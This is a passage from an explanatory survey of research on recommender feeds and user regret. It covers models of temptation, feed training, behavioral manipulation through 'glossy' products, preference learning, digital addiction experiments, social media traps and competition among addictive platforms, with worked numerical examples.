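Her ability to leave also limits how much she can lose. With these numbers, she can't lose more than 2.5 per session from the unwanted part, because 2.5 is the full value of the part she wanted and she quits if she loses more. This limit depends on her being able to estimate what a session is worth and act on that estimate. It may fail if habit or social pressure keeps her on the app, or if she is slow to learn how good the content is.

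Some of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the conflict. In the model, unwanted items are worth nothing to her, but a mediocre video is usually worth something. If each unwanted item were worth 0.5, a feed with p at 0.75 would leave her with a net value of 1 instead of −0.5, and she would stay. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones. That seems right for someone who wanted to be asleep by midnight, but less so for someone who enjoys gossip and feels she shouldn't. The model also describes a static user on a feed that doesn't adapt to her during a session.

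### How much foresight it takes to train a feed

A user of a real feed can do more than stay or leave. She can skip tempting items in the hope that the recommender will stop showing them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* gives a model of what this takes. System 2 now decides whether to engage with each item, and system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a woman puts on a music app while she works. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and once she presses play, the singer keeps her listening longer. The platform earns more from longer listening. It doesn't know whether she is working or relaxing, and it guesses from which recommendations she accepts. (A chatbot that charges per call has a similar conflict with an engineer who wants a quick answer.)

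Suppose she listens to the singer for ten minutes at a time and to calm music for four. If she accepts the singer more than 40% of the time, the platform gets more listening by recommending the singer, even with full information about her behavior. To get calm music instead, she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time, and each time she refuses, she misses whatever she would have got out of the song.

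In the hardest case, so many other users want the tempting content that the platform recommends it by default. Let calm music be worth r_b to her and the singer r_a, with r_b the larger. Refusing the singer costs r_a once and gains r_b − r_a at every later step. It pays only if she looks far enough ahead, and the model measures how far by an effective horizon, roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account. The horizon must exceed

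r_b / (r_b − r_a)

If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.8, she has to look about 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 0.95, she has to look 20 ahead, and if the singer is worth 0.2, hardly more than one. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting content is nearly as good as what she really wants.

A user who looks far enough ahead takes a fixed total loss while training the feed and then gets what she wants, so her average regret falls toward zero. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time and loses 0.2 per recommendation for as long as she uses the app. Her regret persists because she is impatient, not because her taste has changed.

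If enough other users share her interests, the platform may recommend calm music from the start. A more far-sighted algorithm is sometimes easier to steer, because even slight reluctance from users like her is enough to influence it. Far-sighted recommenders looked worse in the simulations of user tampering, but the recommender in those simulations could change its users, while this one can only learn who they are.

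An extra button can lighten the burden. Suppose she can click to show that she doesn't want an item, at a small cost c to herself. The click tells the platform which kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer every time to make the point. If ρ is the ratio of the two listening times (4/10 = 0.4 in the example), the horizon she needs falls to

(r_b − ρr_a + c) / (r_b − r_a)

With the singer worth 0.8 and a click subtracting 0.05, she needs to look only 3.65 recommendations ahead instead of 5. But if the singer held her for forty minutes instead of ten, ρ would be 0.1 and she would need to look 4.85 ahead, so the button helps least with the content that is hardest to stop watching.

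She must also still be willing to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time. The platform in the model maximises engagement, and the click works by signalling that recommending the singer won't increase it. If she clicked the button and then listened every time, the platform would have no reason to respond to the click. Real users probably have to do more than these figures suggest, since the model assumes that they know what everything is worth to them and that the platform knows their strategies exactly.

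### A recommender that separates temptation from value

The burden would be lighter if the recommender tried to work out what its users value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, design one that does. They give every item two numbers for each user. "Enrichment" is what she gets out of it, and "temptation" is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest

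choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. Her options always include one thing off the platform. In this invented example λ is 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Popular science show | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Cat video | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
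| Elsewhere: online gambling | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Elsewhere: studying for an exam | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

If she would otherwise gamble, recommending the lecture is useless because she will ignore it. The science show is the best recommendation, since it is tempting enough that she will choose it over gambling, and it is worth more. Adding the cat video to the menu would do harm, because she would pick it over the show. If she would otherwise study, the show would distract her from something better, so the platform should recommend either nothing or the lecture, which she will turn down in favour of her books.

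Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment given her likely alternatives. If her alternative is equally likely to be gambling or studying, the lecture yields an average enrichment of 0.53, the show 0.60 and the cat video 0.20, so the platform should recommend the show. To illustrate the weakness of recommending worthy things, they describe how one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

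The recommender estimates the two numbers by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose, because rating involves more reflection. Clicks and ratings then combine the same two quantities in different proportions, so the recommender can estimate each quantity separately. The platform also has to ask users roughly how worthwhile their alternatives are, since it can't see what they do when they leave.

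In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this recommender gave users more enrichment than ones that ranked items by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate everything from data. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment when users' alternatives were worse than what the platform offered, because it kept users away from those alternatives. Engagement can therefore be a reasonable goal for a recommender when the user would otherwise be gambling.

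The recommender also did best in a test using MovieLens ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed them from the dates of ratings. They also assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, and simulated viewers who behaved as their model predicts, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is right. They say the method suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than X or Facebook, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it. A platform that earns money from viewing time also has little reason to help a student stop watching and study.

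### Posts that conflict with users' values

Data are needed to tell whether the two motives diverge on a large platform. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a survey on how much she cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A browser extension collected her feeds, and a language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then compared the posts from accounts each user followed to see which ones the algorithm was more likely to promote to her "For You" feed.

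The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well. The average correlation between how important users considered each value and how often it appeared in those accounts' posts was 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between users' values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a replication. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others.

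Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, but their replies followed this pattern much less, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post she agrees with and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For a post that annoys her, both chances are 1%. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the first post scores 0.13 and the second 0.28, so the annoying post ranks higher although she is far less likely to like or reply to it.

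This fits the idea that people reply on impulse (system 1) before they have considered whether the argument is worth having (system 2). But the evidence for it is thin. The personal engagement data came from 149 people and 961 actions, of which about 65 would have been replies, and Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour. That goes further than the study, which compared feeds at one time and didn't track any drift.

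Users also don't always regret seeing something that conflicts with their values. A user who cares little about tradition may be glad to have read a good post in its defence. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues is better evidence of regret, because they asked users directly and found that they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown them more tweets from their own side.

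Several of the same researchers have built a browser extension that lets people set the weight of each value with sliders and then re-ranks their feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average agreement of 0.06 on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). This shows that the engagement ranking does not reflect the values people chose, but not that people are better off with the new feed, since a random shuffle would also score about zero. People recognised the re-ranked feed 72.6% of the time when it promoted one value and 61.5% when it promoted several.

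### Telling the feed what to show

Large platforms have begun to let users give such instructions in words. On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced controls on Facebook that let people add or remove interests by typing into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it also combines the instructions with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*).

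In the two-system model, a typed instruction comes from system 2, while the existing signals come partly from system 1. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what happens when the two conflict. Meta's description doesn't settle this. Suppose a user tells the system to stop showing gambling clips, and it lowers its estimate of her interest from 0.8 to zero. A few clips still get through, and she watches them as avidly as ever. If each session moves the estimate a tenth of the way back toward 0.8, it reaches 0.52 after ten sessions, and the feed is much of the way back to what it was before she complained. She would have to repeat the instruction regularly, which is the kind of burden the button was meant to reduce.

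Other controls are limited in similar ways. A reset on Instagram clears the recommendations, but the system then learns again from behaviour. TikTok states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can make requests of the algorithm in a public post, but according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, each request lapses after three days. That is long enough for someone following a football tournament, but too short for someone trying to give up gambling clips.

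Trattner proposes that a request to pause or remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the user changes it, even if she reads a related article. A request to see less of a topic could still adapt to her behaviour. He also proposes that platforms explain what they will show instead, and suggests testing whether excluded topics come back early. European law doesn't yet require this. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them, and the largest must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that user feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

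Written instructions can express wishes about a whole feed better than buttons attached to single posts can. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* judged their news feeds as a whole, weighing qualities such as the balance of perspectives. The researchers concluded that a feed should help people reflect on what they value as well as give them controls. Someone who has never thought about how she wants to spend her evenings may have little to write, and Trattner points out that many people never open the settings at all.

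## Attractive but poor content: regret when users learn slowly

Some users regret a choice because they mistook it for something better, unlike the impulsive viewer, who foresees that the feed will keep her longer than she wants. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that can predict such mistakes. It calls a product "glossy" if some feature hides the product's poor quality for a while. In a mobile game such as Candy Crush or FarmVille, the gloss might be sophisticated graphics or easy early levels.

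### What the user learns

In the model, a good product is worth 1 to the user at every moment and a poor one is worth 0. She can't tell them apart at first, and starts with a belief μ₀ that a given product is good. A good product never produces bad news. A poor product without gloss produces it at rate γ, so she finds out after 1/γ weeks on average. A share λ of poor products start out glossy. These produce no bad news until their gloss wears off, which happens at rate ρ, and from then on they produce it at rate γ. The user knows all of this, including λ.

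As long as no bad news arrives, her belief rises by Bayes's rule:

μₜ = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)Lₜ)

Here Lₜ is the chance that a poor product would have produced no bad news by time t. It follows from formulas that Acemoglu and colleagues derive in their online appendix:

Lₜ = λ(γe^(−ρt) − ρe^(−γt))/(γ − ρ) + (1 − λ)e^(−γt)

The first term covers poor products that are glossy, and the second covers poor products that aren't. In the model, she can't directly observe how much she is getting from a product, so bad news is her only sign of its quality. This assumption fits a credit card with delayed costs better than a video, which most people can judge while they watch it.

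The platform offers one product at a time and charges μₜ, the most the user will pay. If it knows no more than she does, it starts with the product she rates highest and moves to the next one when bad news arrives. She then breaks even on average, because her beliefs are right on average and she pays exactly what she expects the product to be worth.

This changes when the platform can use data on similar users to identify which products are glossy for her. She doesn't realise the platform has this information, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers. This is her only reasoning error in the model.

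### When better data help and when they hurt

If the platform knows that a product is glossy, it knows that the product is poor and that bad news will eventually end its sales. This is a reason to offer something else, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the helpfulness effect. But the platform also knows that the bad news won't arrive yet, so the price and the user's belief that the product is good will rise in the meantime. They call this reason to offer the glossy product the manipulation effect.

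Depending on ρ, the platform may prefer a product that the user thinks is slightly worse than the alternative. It prefers the plain product if gloss wears off fast enough, and the glossy one if gloss wears off slowly enough.

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare her average outcome with and without the platform's extra knowledge, for initial beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any values of γ, λ and the discount rate, the extra knowledge benefits both her and the platform if fading is fast enough. If fading is slow enough, the platform gains, she loses, and the two together are worse off. The theorems don't cover the speeds in between.

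### A glossy game and a plain one

Suppose a platform sells weekly access to two mobile games, and the user gives each a 50% chance of being good. One poor game in five is glossy. The user takes a week on average to notice that a plain game is poor, and the platform discounts the future at 10% a week. The platform knows that the first game is glossy and therefore poor. It knows only that the second is plain, which raises the chance that it's good from 50% to 56%.

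For each game, the platform calculates the average price it can charge until bad news arrives, giving later weeks less weight. It starts with the game that has the higher average.

| Average life of the gloss | Average time until she finds out | Average price, glossy game | Average price, plain game | Platform's first choice | Her total payments for the glossy game, if it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
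| Half a week | 1.5 weeks | 0.690 | 0.915 | Plain | 1.1 |
| 10 weeks | 11 weeks | 0.808 | 0.850 | Plain | 9.5 |
| 50 weeks | 51 weeks | 0.807 | 0.805 | Glossy | 46 |
| 100 weeks | 101 weeks | 0.803 | 0.795 | Glossy | 92 |

If the gloss lasts half a week, the glossy game sells only in the first weeks, when she is still unsure and the price is low, while the plain game may go on selling as the price approaches 1. If the gloss lasts 100 weeks, the glossy game is the safer one to sell. Her belief in it reaches 67% after one week and 84% after five, and bad news is very unlikely in that time, whereas she may find out within days that the plain game is poor. The platform switches to the glossy game when the gloss lasts about 40 weeks. It would switch sooner if she thought more highly of the glossy game than the plain one at the start.

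Even at 100 weeks, leading with the glossy game raises the platform's revenue by only about 0.5%, but it lowers the average quality of what she plays, discounted in the same way, from 0.56 to 0.05. With these numbers, a small penalty or a little concern for its reputation would be enough to change the platform's choice. Heavier manipulation also gained little in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, where a much less manipulative policy earned about as many clicks as polarising the readers.

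### Larger catalogues

More choice can hurt a consumer here, although it normally helps. If the gloss hardly ever wears off, the platform offers her a glossy game whenever it has one, and she is stuck with it. A platform with more games is more likely to have one. If she gives every game a 50% chance of being good and one poor game in five is glossy, each game has a 10% chance of being glossy. A platform with 5 games then has at least one glossy game 41% of the time, and one with 20 games 88% of the time.

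Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an extra product lowers a user's average outcome and raises the platform's profit under three conditions. Gloss must last long enough, the user's initial beliefs about the products must all be close to one half, and the platform must already have a minimum number of products, which depends on λ (three are enough in the example). The second condition matters because a user with strong, well-founded opinions is harder to divert to a glossy product she thinks less of.

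### If the user understood the platform

All this changes her beliefs but not her tastes. She wants a good game throughout, and she would stop paying for the glossy one at once if somebody told her the truth about it. The welfare standards that disagreed about cooking videos and gambling clips therefore agree here, since the glossy game is a loss by her initial, later and considered preferences. Felt regret is a poor guide, though, because if she were surveyed in week five, she would be 84% sure that she had chosen well.

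She could protect herself by treating any offer other than her favourite product as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could then make no use of what it knows about gloss, so it also couldn't steer her away from poor products.

They suggest transparency as one possible remedy, but it can backfire. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that sells a familiar product and a more profitable new one, and chooses which a consumer sees first. If she can't see how the algorithm works, then in the platform's best outcome it always shows the profitable product first. If she understands the algorithm, she can infer something from its choice about which product suits her.

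This helps her when the new product has a moderate chance of being the better match, because the platform then makes first place a good sign. When the chance is low, the platform does better by making first place a bad sign, which encourages her to look at the other product. A consumer with no time to look further buys whatever comes first, and transparency leaves her worse off.

### Whether the regret ends

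With a fixed catalogue, the user's regret in the glossiness model persists only if gloss never wears off. If it does wear off, every poor product eventually produces bad news, and she never buys it again. A good product never produces bad news, so once the platform reaches one, it keeps selling it. Her total losses may be large, but they are finite, so their weekly average falls toward zero.

But a feed's catalogue keeps growing. Suppose a new game with a 50-week gloss is always ready when she sees through the last one. She learns the truth about each game too late for it to help her with the next, so she loses about 46 every 51 weeks, or 0.9 a week, for as long as she uses the platform.

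This requires her never to learn about the platform itself. In the model, bad news about one game doesn't affect her opinion of the others. A real user who met five poor games in a row, after expecting only a 3% chance of that, might well begin to doubt the recommendations. An earlier version, *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023), leaves open whether manipulation would last or fade as users got used to it. It also calls for evidence that platforms manipulate users at all, since its own results are purely theoretical.

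### Good recommendations that teach little

So far, the user has known what she wants but misjudged the product. She may also be unsure of her own tastes, and a recommender affects how much she learns about them. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, compare a user who always follows the recommender with one who always chooses for herself. Their recommender has the same goal as the user, so any harm it does comes from her following good advice.

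Before watching a film, the user can see some of its features, such as its genre, but not others, such as a surprise ending. The recommender has other people's ratings, which reflect both kinds. Let g be the average gap in enjoyment between the best film for her and the best one she could identify from visible features, even if she knew her tastes perfectly. If she chooses for herself, her total regret over T films is at least gT, so it is persistent whenever g is above zero. If she follows the recommender, her total regret is at most

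√(2σ²kHT)

where σ measures the randomness in her enjoyment, k is the number of underlying dimensions of taste the recommender has to learn, and H is its initial uncertainty about which film is best for her. This grows more slowly than T, so her average regret goes to zero.

Rafieian and Zuo take σ = 0.5 and k = 40 from earlier work on films. If there are 1,000 films, g is half a rating point, and the recommender starts with no information about which film is best for the user, following it is guaranteed to be better on average after about 550 films, even in the worst case. In their tests on MovieLens ratings, the recommender quickly overtook even a simulated user who knew her own preferences for the visible features.

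But the follower learns less about herself. To measure this, Rafieian and Zuo define "counterfactual regret" as the regret she would have if the recommender were unavailable for one round and she had to choose alone. They took 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films, set aside 20 of each person's films as a test, and simulated how each person would have learned from the rest, treating their real ratings as a measure of their enjoyment. The follower had the lowest regret while she had the recommender. Without it, she chose worse than the user who had always chosen for herself, probably because a recommender that quickly finds what she likes shows her too little else.

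Switching the recommender off at random 30% of the time largely solved the problem. The simulated user then learned almost as much as the one who always chose alone, and her regret stayed close to the follower's. This result comes from a simulation rather than observations of real people, and it depends on how people explore when left to themselves. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports on a related study about learning facts, which suggests that people may form a biased understanding of a subject when an algorithm tailors information to their behaviour.

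A user who depends on a recommender has little to regret while it serves her goals. But she knows her own tastes less well, and this harms her if the recommender disappears or starts to favour items that earn the platform more, because she is less able to tell when an item doesn't suit her.

### Exposure that leaves mistakes in place

Rafieian and Zuo's follower learns slowly because she sees too little variety. In Della Lena and colleagues' model of preference discovery, the wrong pattern of exposure can make a consumer's mistake about her own tastes worse. Her tastes are fixed, unlike those of Knight's listener, and she estimates them from everything she has consumed. If a clip that mixes two subjects turns out better than she expected, she can't tell which subject made it better.

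Suppose a user thinks cooking is worth 0.6 to her, but it's actually worth 0.5. She thinks music is worth 0.55, but it's actually worth 0.65. She has seen one clip of each on its own. The feed then shows her a clip that is 40% cooking and 60% music. She expects 0.57 and on average gets 0.59, so she raises both estimates. Her estimate for music moves closer to the true value, but her estimate for cooking, which was already too high, moves further away.

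If the feed shows her only this mix from then on, her estimates settle at about 0.615 for cooking and 0.573 for music. She then predicts her enjoyment of the mix perfectly but still wrongly ranks cooking above music. Whenever she picks between them herself, she chooses cooking and loses 0.15, so her regret persists however much she watches. One more clip of each subject on its own would have brought her average estimates to 0.55 for cooking and 0.60 for music, which is the right order.

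Della Lena and colleagues prove that her mistakes disappear in the long run only if her experiences keep varying in every direction, so that no combination of subjects always appears in the same proportions. She learns fastest if she gets each subject alone and equally often. Even then, her total squared error after t experiences is proportional to n²/t, where n is the number of subjects. With twice as many subjects, she needs four times as many experiences to reach the same total squared error.

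A platform can slow her learning without knowing her mistakes by repeating whatever combination has dominated her past viewing, which is roughly what a feed that favours popular items does. To speed up her learning, it would show combinations that go against that pattern, for example by giving more weight to subjects she has rarely seen together with the usual ones. The researchers illustrate the model with box-office data but don't test whether real viewers learn this way.

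A platform wants her to learn only if her correct belief is more profitable than her mistaken one. In their example, the platform is a monopolist that charges what she thinks a product is worth. If it cares enough about later sales, it compares the profit from her favourite product at its inflated value with the profit from the best product at its true value. If cooking and music cost the same to supply, and it can charge 0.6 for cooking while she overrates it or 0.65 for music once she knows its value to her, it teaches her to appreciate music. If music were worth only 0.58 to her, it would still be the better choice for her, but the platform would earn more by keeping her wrong about cooking.

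## Why users stay with a feed they regret

The user who overrates cooking has no reason to leave her feed, because she doesn't know what she is missing. Other users say they wish they spent less time on a feed, yet they keep opening the app when they could delete it in a few seconds. Habit and weak self-control could explain this. Users may also stay because other people do, if being on an app is unpleasant but being the only one off it is worse. A third explanation is that platforms make their services hard to put down, and competition may not produce anything better to switch to. Experiments support the first two explanations, while the third rests mostly on theory.

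### Habit and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) treats addiction as a combination of habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app more today raises demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem means that a person uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. The experiment measured the two separately.

In the spring of 2020, they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the analysis started at an average of 153 minutes a day. (The total includes web browsing, so "social media" is a slightly loose name for it.)

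To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This came to $2.50 for each hour off the apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the next three.

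To measure self-control, the researchers let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% set ones strict enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had them at the end. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

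### How present use raises later demand

In Allcott and colleagues' model, past use builds up a "habit stock" s. If x is the minutes of use per day in a three-week period, then

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the habit fades. A larger stock makes each further minute more rewarding, so use goes up. The formula for her enjoyment stays the same throughout, as with Stigler and Becker's music lover.

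If the user doesn't look ahead, her use is a constant plus k times the stock, and we can roughly estimate k and ρ from the bonus results. A cut of 56 minutes led to a cut of 19 in the next period, so kρ is about 0.34. The cut then shrank to 12, which implies that ρ is about 0.29 and k is about 1.2.

If weak self-control directly adds 22 minutes a day, the amount that the limits removed, her use in the first period is 22 minutes higher than it would otherwise be. The habit this creates raises the increase to 29 minutes in the second period and 34 in the third, and it levels off at about 42. In the researchers' full model, which allows for some foresight, the long-run increase is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

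By the same calculation, though, the effect of the time limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits faded. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. The researchers suggest that people lost some motivation. That is plausible, but it means the 31% depends a good deal on the model.

Participants knew about the habit and correctly predicted that their reduced use would last after the bonus ended. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it began, and someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. They cut back by only 5 minutes a day, about 12% of what the model predicts for a fully attentive user. People without the bonus or the limits also underestimated their future use, but only by about 4%.

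### What overuse costs

If self-control problems add 48 minutes a day for as long as someone uses these apps, her regret is persistent when judged only by what she would have chosen in advance, but it may be small. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, put the average loss at $4.62 over three weeks, or less than 30 cents for each excess hour. They add that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it. A user like this would be poorly served by quitting, because she would also lose the use she values. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' session model stays for the same reason.

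Participants vary widely around the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, while 19% said their phones made their lives worse.

The bonus for using the apps less raised an index of wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. People had cut their use for just a few weeks, and larger effects might take longer to appear.

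The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms. The participants were adult volunteers, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably made the limits more effective than they would be in a settings menu. Because the researchers didn't vary what the apps recommended, their results show that people overuse these apps, but not how much of the overuse is due to the recommender.

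### When everyone else is there

Even a user with perfect self-control could be stuck with a feed she regrets. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students in 2023 what four weeks of TikTok or Instagram were worth to them. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate her own account while everyone else stayed. Then they asked how much she would need if the other participating students at her university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they let her choose between keeping things as they were and having all participating students, including herself, deactivate. A student who preferred the shutdown could show how strongly she preferred it by turning down money offered for keeping the app running.

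| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| If she alone would leave | $55 | $47 |
| If the others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| If everyone would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit by themselves but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more for that, $65 on average.

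Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Let u(1, X) be a student's wellbeing if she uses the app when a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) her wellbeing if she doesn't. If nobody uses it, her wellbeing is zero. She is in a trap when

u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0

If we take the averages at face value, she uses TikTok because it leaves her at −$24, while being left out would leave her $55 lower, at −$79.

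Her tastes don't have to change. Suppose she has always disliked the app and has always disliked being left out. When only a few classmates have joined, she misses little by staying off, so she stays off. As more join, she misses more jokes and invitations, until being left out is worse than using the app. The function u stays the same, and only X changes. She also doesn't have to hold false beliefs or lack self-control. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using the platforms.

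Whether she has user regret depends on which alternatives count as available. She has none compared with leaving TikTok by herself, because that would make her $55 worse off. But if the alternative is a campus where nobody uses TikTok, she loses $24 every four weeks for as long as the trap lasts. She can't make everyone else leave, so her regret persists even though she is doing the best she can.

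### How firm the evidence for a trap is

The results for TikTok are stronger than those for Instagram. The median Instagram user put a positive value of $10 on keeping the platform for everyone, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. The order reversed when users were asked a simpler question, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. One question was about a campus and the other about the whole world, but the reversal still suggests that the exact dollar amounts deserve little weight.

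Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% still preferred a world without Instagram. The campus-wide shutdown never happened, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of it going ahead at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly, so doubt about the shutdown doesn't seem to explain the negative values.

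Some students may simply dislike seeing others on their phones, or dislike large technology companies. The researchers therefore ran the same experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep for everyone, so the method doesn't always produce negative values. But this only partly answers the objection, because few people resent map apps.

Getting people to leave together may be harder than it sounds. The second row of the table shows that students still put a positive value on access when the others had been asked to leave. They may like being among the few who still see what is going on, and so be tempted to come back. People might also move to another app. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps considerably more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left.

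Habit and social influence may reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse makes an app more attractive to her friends, the friends use it more and then form habits of their own. The researchers' estimate of 31% does not include this effect.

### Easy to leave, hard to put down

The time limits and the trap take the app as given, but a platform chooses its design. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model a service whose addictiveness d has two effects. A higher d makes the service less worth joining, but once the user has joined, it makes each further minute more valuable to her. In one version, her benefit from spending attention a on a platform is

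1 − e^(−(a − d))

and attention costs her 0.5 per unit. If d rises by 0.1, she has to spend 0.1 more to get the same benefit, much as a smoker who has built up a tolerance needs more nicotine. She foresees this when she decides whether to join. The platform is free, and it earns money in proportion to her attention.

Competition has two opposing effects on d. A user with an alternative can more easily drop a bad service, which pushes d down. But a platform with rivals can also gain by taking attention from them, which pushes d up. With this formula, the outcome depends on how much attention she has to spend:

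| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | Her net benefit | Addictiveness, two platforms | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A user with only 0.6 units of attention gives all of it to a single platform even when the platform's addictiveness, d, is zero, so the platform gains nothing by raising d. If there are two platforms, each can take some of her attention from the other by raising d. Both raise it until she is about to drop them, and she ends up worse off than with a monopoly. If she has a full unit of attention, a single platform raises d until she gets no benefit from using it. Two platforms can't raise d that far, because she would drop one and keep the other.

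Competition therefore leaves users worse off when attention is scarce, and attention also becomes scarce when many services compete for the same few hours. Ichihashi and Kim prove that competition harms users at any level of attention if making a service more addictive is expensive enough. In that case, the platforms would also earn more if they all agreed to cap addictiveness.

The table also shows how a legal limit on screen time could help. Cutting her attention from 1.0 to 0.6 leaves her better off whether there is one platform or two, because the platforms respond by becoming less addictive. A limit she set only for herself wouldn't have this effect, since a platform wouldn't redesign its service for one user. Charging for the service could also help, because a platform that earns the same however long she stays has no reason to make it addictive.

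### Users who don't see the harm

Users in Ichihashi and Kim's model understand what they are joining. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) adds users who don't. Two platforms each choose what share h of their feed to fill with harmful content, which keeps people watching longer but leaves them worse off. Rational users take the harm into account when they pick a platform, and naive users ignore it. One platform, the incumbent, is better than the other, the entrant, when both choose the same h.

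Suppose a user spends 1 + h hours on whichever platform she joins. The incumbent is really worth 0.5 − h to her and the entrant 0.3 − h, while not joining is worth zero. If the platforms earn the same from every hour, their choices depend on how many users are rational:

| Share of rational users | Incumbent alone | Average user's benefit | Incumbent facing the entrant | Average user's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
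| 10% | All harmful | −0.45 | All harmful | −0.45 |
| 30% | Half harmful | 0 | All harmful 92% of the time | About −0.32 |
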